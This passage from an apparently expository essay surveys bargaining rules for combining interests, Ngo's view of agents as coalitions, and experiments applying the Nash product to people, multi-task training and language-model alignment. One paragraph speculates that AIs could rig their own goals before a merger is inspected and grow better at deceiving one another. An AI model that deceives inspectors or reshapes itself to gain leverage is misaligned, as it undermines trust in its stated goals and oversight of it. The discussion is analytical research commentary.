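None of these procedures guarantees a good compromise. A part that cares what the agent will do with a forecast may accept a loss to move the price, and one that expects more auctions may bid high now to mislead its rivals. The random vote encourages honesty, because a part that votes for anything but its favourite only makes that favourite less likely to win. But the vote can miss a plan that is better for one part and no worse for the other. Alice would vote for "kitchen always" and Bob for "garden always", so each would expect 3, while the weather-dependent plan would give Alice 3 and Bob 5.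 They could promise to vote for that plan, with a payment from Bob to Alice, but each would then do better by secretly voting for their own favourite.

Cutting and choosing, which Ngo offers as the best-known incentive-compatible procedure, has a similar weakness. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Alice likes both equally, and Bob likes only chocolate. If Alice knows this, she can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and she gets almost three quarters of the cake. The procedure guarantees each of them half by their own standards, but Alice gains by using what she knows about Bob.

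### Would ideal parties still merge?

Critics object that rational parties would reject any merger that isn't Pareto-optimal, since another merger would be better for both. Every Pareto-optimal result maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. If several results tie, the parties can toss a coin before merging, though realistic cases may have no ties. Even when Alice and Bob value every slice equally, the merged agent can give each whole cake to whoever is easier to supply. Each may then expect more cake than they would get alone.

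Ngo answers that real bargaining is never this ideal. In a marriage, each partner makes some decisions alone, so their choices will sometimes clash, and the result is not Pareto-optimal. They could avoid the clashes by giving one partner complete control, on the condition that this partner takes the other's interests into account. But once in control, that partner would have no incentive to do so. Both may therefore prefer to keep some power and accept the inefficiency.

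AIs might escape this problem through secure joint construction, in which two AIs watch a new AI being built with agreed source code and then hand over their resources to it. Ngo replies that this works only if the code contains a utility function that both can read and combine, so it would not help with a neural network that nobody can interpret. An AI could also improve its bargaining position by changing itself before the merger. For example, if it claims to get very angry without cake, it could make the claim true before anyone inspects it.

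Critics suggest that another advanced AI could infer an AI's original goals from its training records, or that AIs could learn to reveal their inner workings verifiably. Ngo doubts the first suggestion, because AIs will get better at deceiving as well as at detecting deception. A method of mutual inspection would remove much of the case for coalitions, so the dispute partly depends on whether anyone can develop such a method. Simple goals would also be easier to inspect and combine, which might pressure AIs and people to simplify their goals before joining a merger.

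Other critics doubt that competent agents need bargaining parts. A basic chess program, for example, searches for good moves with one fixed measure of success. The small organisms that make up a Portuguese man o' war work together so closely that the colony behaves like a single animal. Ngo accepts that coalitions and single maximizers would behave alike in the limit of perfect planning, but expects even agents well beyond human ability to plan imperfectly. When planning is imperfect, a part that cannot follow a clever plan may still be right that such plans tend to fail.

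*Alignment as epistemic system governance under compression*, an undated and unfunded project by Tanwisuth, addresses a related risk, that when several components act on one compressed summary, it may leave out a disagreement that still matters to the decision. Tanwisuth aims to work out when a coalition is justified in acting as a single agent. Ngo's version also lacks a formal theory, and nobody has yet proved that bargaining parts would choose his combination of markets, auctions and votes.

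## What tests with people and trained models show

Ngo's coalitions are still only a proposal, but researchers have tested simpler rules for combining interests by asking people which compromise is best and by training neural networks on several objectives at once. The Nash product often does better than a plain sum, though sometimes for reasons that have little to do with bargaining.

### Which compromise people choose

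In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked US adults to advise an imaginary health department. Each scenario had three equal groups and three proposals, and participants picked the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal took $51 off the cost of a medical visit for everyone, and another took $101 off for two groups and $1 off for the third. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 to 153), but the equal one has the larger Nash product (132,651 to 10,201). Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times or years of life.

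Participants saw a bar chart in which area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart in which volume represented the product, both charts, or only the numbers. Each condition had 102 participants and produced 216 answers to scenarios in which the rules disagreed. Guessing would match each rule 33% of the time.

| Visual aid | Chose the Nash product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
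| One chart (two conditions) | 76% and 67% | 12% and 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |
| Figures only | 54% | 17% |

Confusion partly explains the figures-only result. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of answers in the figures-only condition picked it, compared with 64% to 76% in the other conditions.

The two rules usually agree. When every amount was 1, 51 or 101, they disagreed in 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios, or less than 1%. When amounts could be anything from 1 to 101, they disagreed in about 17%, and participants again preferred the Nash product. Moore and colleagues also applied both rules to existing collections of moral judgements. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, which lists the values for and against an action, and in 89 of 12,600 from the Moral Machine project on self-driving cars.

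The table's results come from the scenarios with three possible amounts. With equal groups, these amounts allow only one kind of clear disagreement, between giving everyone 51 and giving two groups 101 and the third 1. Most participants therefore refused to leave one group with almost nothing, and a rule that maximized the lowest gain would have given the same result. In separate comparisons, Moore and colleagues found that participants preferred the Nash product to this rule and to a sum with a penalty for inequality.

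The amounts were in dollars, minutes, days and years, not utilities. If the second $50 off a bill is worth less than half as much as the first, adding up utilities also favours $51 for everyone. So the experiment can't show whether people multiply utilities or add utilities that have diminishing returns. Participants also had no stake in the result, and the outcome of every proposal was certain. Their answers are good evidence that onlookers find the Nash product's compromises reasonable, but not that the parties themselves would accept them or keep to them after bad luck.

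### Which compromise language models choose

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to several language models, with written instructions for calculating the sum or the product instead of the charts. When the two rules favored different proposals, GPT-4 chose the Nash product's proposal more often than people did. But when the rules agreed, it did no better than chance in three of the four conditions. A model that was multiplying the gains should have done well on those cases. GPT-4 may instead have picked proposals with equal figures, which would give the Nash answer whenever the rules disagreed. It beat chance in the scenarios with a wider range of amounts, while smaller models performed close to chance.

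*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), by contrast, found that most of the 20 models it tested favoured total productivity when distributing tasks among simulated recipients, even though this led to severe inequality. Limiting the length of their answers or framing the task to apply social influence easily changed their allocations. A developer who wants a model to follow a particular rule therefore can't rely on its default behaviour.

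### Bargaining between gradients

A developer can instead build the rule into training. A neural network learns in many small steps, each of which changes its parameters. For each task i, let gᵢ be the negative gradient of the task's error, which points in the direction in which the error falls fastest and whose length is how fast it falls. If a developer adds these vectors for several tasks, the longest can determine the direction of the step.

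Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat each step as a bargain between the tasks. They can agree on any change Δ up to a fixed length, and the disagreement point is no change. Task i's utility is gᵢ · Δ, which is roughly how much its error falls. The change with the largest Nash product is

Δ = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₙgₙ, where αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ · Δ),

rescaled to the permitted length. Each task's weight is one divided by its gain, as in any Nash solution with equal bargaining power. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) adds unequal powers.

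Suppose two tasks have vectors of length 10 and 1 at right angles, and the step has length 1. A step along the sum of the vectors gives gains of 9.95 and 0.10, while the Nash step gives 7.07 and 0.71. The dominant task's gain falls by less than a third, and the other's rises to about seven times its size. If one task's vector hinders another task, the hindered task's weight rises to compensate.

These are many small bargains, each starting where the previous one left the network. They may not lead to the Nash solution for the finished network, just as a robot that bargains every morning can miss the plan it would have chosen by bargaining once. The process stops when no small step would help every task.

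On a quantum-chemistry dataset, Navon and colleagues compared one network shared across tasks with a separate network for each task. The shared network performed on average 177.6% worse than the separate ones when trained on the plain sum of the tasks' losses, and 62.0% worse when trained with Nash bargaining. A simpler method that only corrected for differences in scale between the losses reduced the gap to 77.8%, so most of the improvement did not require bargaining.

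Later results are mixed. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) reports a test on images of handwritten digits in which an equal-weight sum scored −1.0% on classification and −16.9% on a second task (higher is better for both). Nash bargaining scored −1.7% and −4.4%, raising the average from −9.0% to −3.1%, but several other methods averaged about −2.1%. *AutoScale* (2025) cites large-scale studies in which a weighted sum did as well as specialized methods or better. Good weights are hard to find without a lot of computation, which is the main practical reason to use a rule that calculates them at every step.

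### The same method in language models

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of combining objectives in language models, including Navon's. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. In one test, the objectives were following instructions, helpfulness (measured by length, up to 150 words) and conciseness.

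| Method | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 | 0.771 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 | 0.754 |

Nash bargaining scored slightly lower than the other method, both on average and on the lowest-scoring objective. Even the product of its three scores was lower, at 0.41 compared with 0.45. But Nash bargaining's helpfulness score had a standard deviation of 0.307 across three runs, so the test doesn't establish which method is better.

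On mathematics problems, the result depended on the model. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, both Nash bargaining and the plain sum made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. With the newer Qwen3-1.7B, Nash bargaining improved brevity, clarity and accuracy, while accuracy under the plain sum fell by 0.20 from its peak. Most of the other methods also avoided this fall, so Nash bargaining had no special advantage.

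### Rewarding a geometric mean

Developers can also put the product directly into the reward. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the geometric mean of two scores, one for the user's welfare and one for the model's own, and compared it with a model trained on an equally weighted sum of the same scores.

| Test questions | User: sum | User: geometric mean | Model: sum | Model: geometric mean |
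|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.626 | 0.611 |
| Writing | 0.397 | 0.465 | 0.780 | 0.753 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.816 |
| Safety | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| Average | 0.482 | 0.540 | 0.752 | 0.751 |

The user, who was worse off throughout, gained on all four sets of questions, and the model's average barely changed. The total was therefore higher too, although the model trained on the sum should have had the highest total if training had fully succeeded. Similarly, training on the user's welfare alone gave the user only 0.378 in mathematics, less than training on the geometric mean did. The geometric mean's advantage may therefore come from a reward that is easier to learn from rather than from a better trade-off between the two parties.

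"The model's welfare" is also a stipulated score. Answer quality makes up 40% of that score and 50% of the user's, so the two parties' interests overlap. Another 40% rewards the model's game-theoretic reasoning, split equally between keeping to the required format and the quality of the payoff table it writes. In a small study with human raters, the model trained on the geometric mean scored 4.15 out of 5, against 3.73 for a model that had only learned from example answers. The raters did not assess the model trained on the sum.

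Zhu and colleagues' model writes out a table of payoffs for the user and itself before it answers, then looks for the combination with the highest geometric mean. A company can edit this table while the model is reasoning, so whoever controls the payoffs can shift the compromise without changing the rule. For instance, adding a penalty for long answers can make the model reply directly instead of asking a clarifying question. Zhu and colleagues present such edits as a way to adapt to different pricing schemes but acknowledge the risk of manipulation.

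*GTAlign* also differs from bargaining over a whole policy because it rewards the geometric mean of the scores within each answer, and training then averages those rewards over answers. Nash's rule would average each party's scores over answers first and then multiply the averages. Training with *GTAlign*'s reward therefore gives the model no incentive to alternate between favoring each party or to choose between them at random.

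Other systems use the geometric mean mainly to stop one objective from being neglected. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains a language model to improve molecules, uses it as a smooth approximation of the minimum. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for ranking items, puts a small floor under each score so that one low score can't reduce the whole reward to zero. The paper also warns that the method doesn't guarantee an improvement on every objective or a Pareto-optimal result.

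The Nash product can also help developers choose between agents they have already trained. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports a simulated game in which the group with the largest harvest collected 1,405 apples. The group with the highest Nash welfare, a measure based on the product of the agents' returns, collected 1,353 and shared them far more evenly. Its Nash welfare was 270, compared with 65 for the other group. But in a second game, choosing by Nash welfare favoured agents that were equal because they all produced less.

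### Groups of people as the parties

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows that developers can miss a good compromise when they fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. In one example, half of a population gives options A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Every pair of options ties in the pooled comparisons, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. If the developer keeps the two groups' answers separate, B has the highest Nash product (the product of the groups' rewards), although a fair coin toss between A and C would give both groups the same expected reward as B. Zhong and colleagues also prove limits on how much errors in the learned rewards can harm the final policy when it is chosen by the sum, the Nash product or the minimum of the rewards. They assume that people answer honestly,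 which bargaining parties may not do.

Learned rewards cause another problem for the Nash product. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) points out that rewards fitted to comparisons may keep each person's ranking roughly right but distort the distances between options. That can move the Nash solution, as the square root did in the tariff example.

Recent experiments with groups have mostly tested training on the average or the minimum of the groups' rewards. *APPA* (2026) compares these with an adaptive way of combining the rewards, using survey questions from eight countries. On one task, the adaptive method raised the worst-off group's score from 0.66–0.72 before training to 0.81–0.84. On another, it did better for that group than training on either the average or the minimum. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, likewise find that maximizing the minimum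 performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority. They improve on it by learning from what the groups have in common. Maximizing the minimum is therefore not always the best way to help the worst-off group, but these results don't show whether maximizing the Nash product would do better.

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025), "Nash" refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, not to the product of the parties' gains.

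### What remains untested about dominance

One objective can take over a model's behaviour even if its weight never changes. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to summarize news with equal weights on coverage, faithfulness and conciseness, its summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage score fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when training is doing too little for it. With COVER, coverage ended with 68% of the total weight but still scored only 0.053, because the extra weight came too late, after the model had settled into writing very short summaries.

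COVER worked better when the decline was gradual. On the mathematics problems, its strongest setting raised the weight on accuracy from 33% to 74% of the total, and final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, though the answers became somewhat less concise. The weights in this study shift over time towards an objective that needs improvement, whereas in Critch's theorem they shift towards the party that predicts better, regardless of how well its goals are being met. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) comes closer to a contest between principals, because a shared language model receives incentives tied to each objective. But influence there depends on those incentives and not on anyone's forecasts.

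The objectives in these training studies have no beliefs, so the studies cannot test the weight shift that Critch and Russell derive for principals whose beliefs differ. The small FrozenLake experiment of 2018 still appears to be the only test in which an agent served principals with different beliefs and shifted their weights according to its observations.

Nobody has therefore shown how quickly one party would come to dominate an agent that learns from real people, whose beliefs are vague and change as they think, or whether a model trained to please several groups would start to favour the better forecasters without an explicit rule. Researchers could use the cake problem as a simple test with people. They could recruit pairs who disagree about a series of events, let them choose between equal shares and weights that shift towards the better forecaster, and allow the person who loses weight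 to renegotiate partway through. The first choices would show whether people want the Pareto-optimal deal, and the later ones would show how much weight they can lose before they try to renegotiate.
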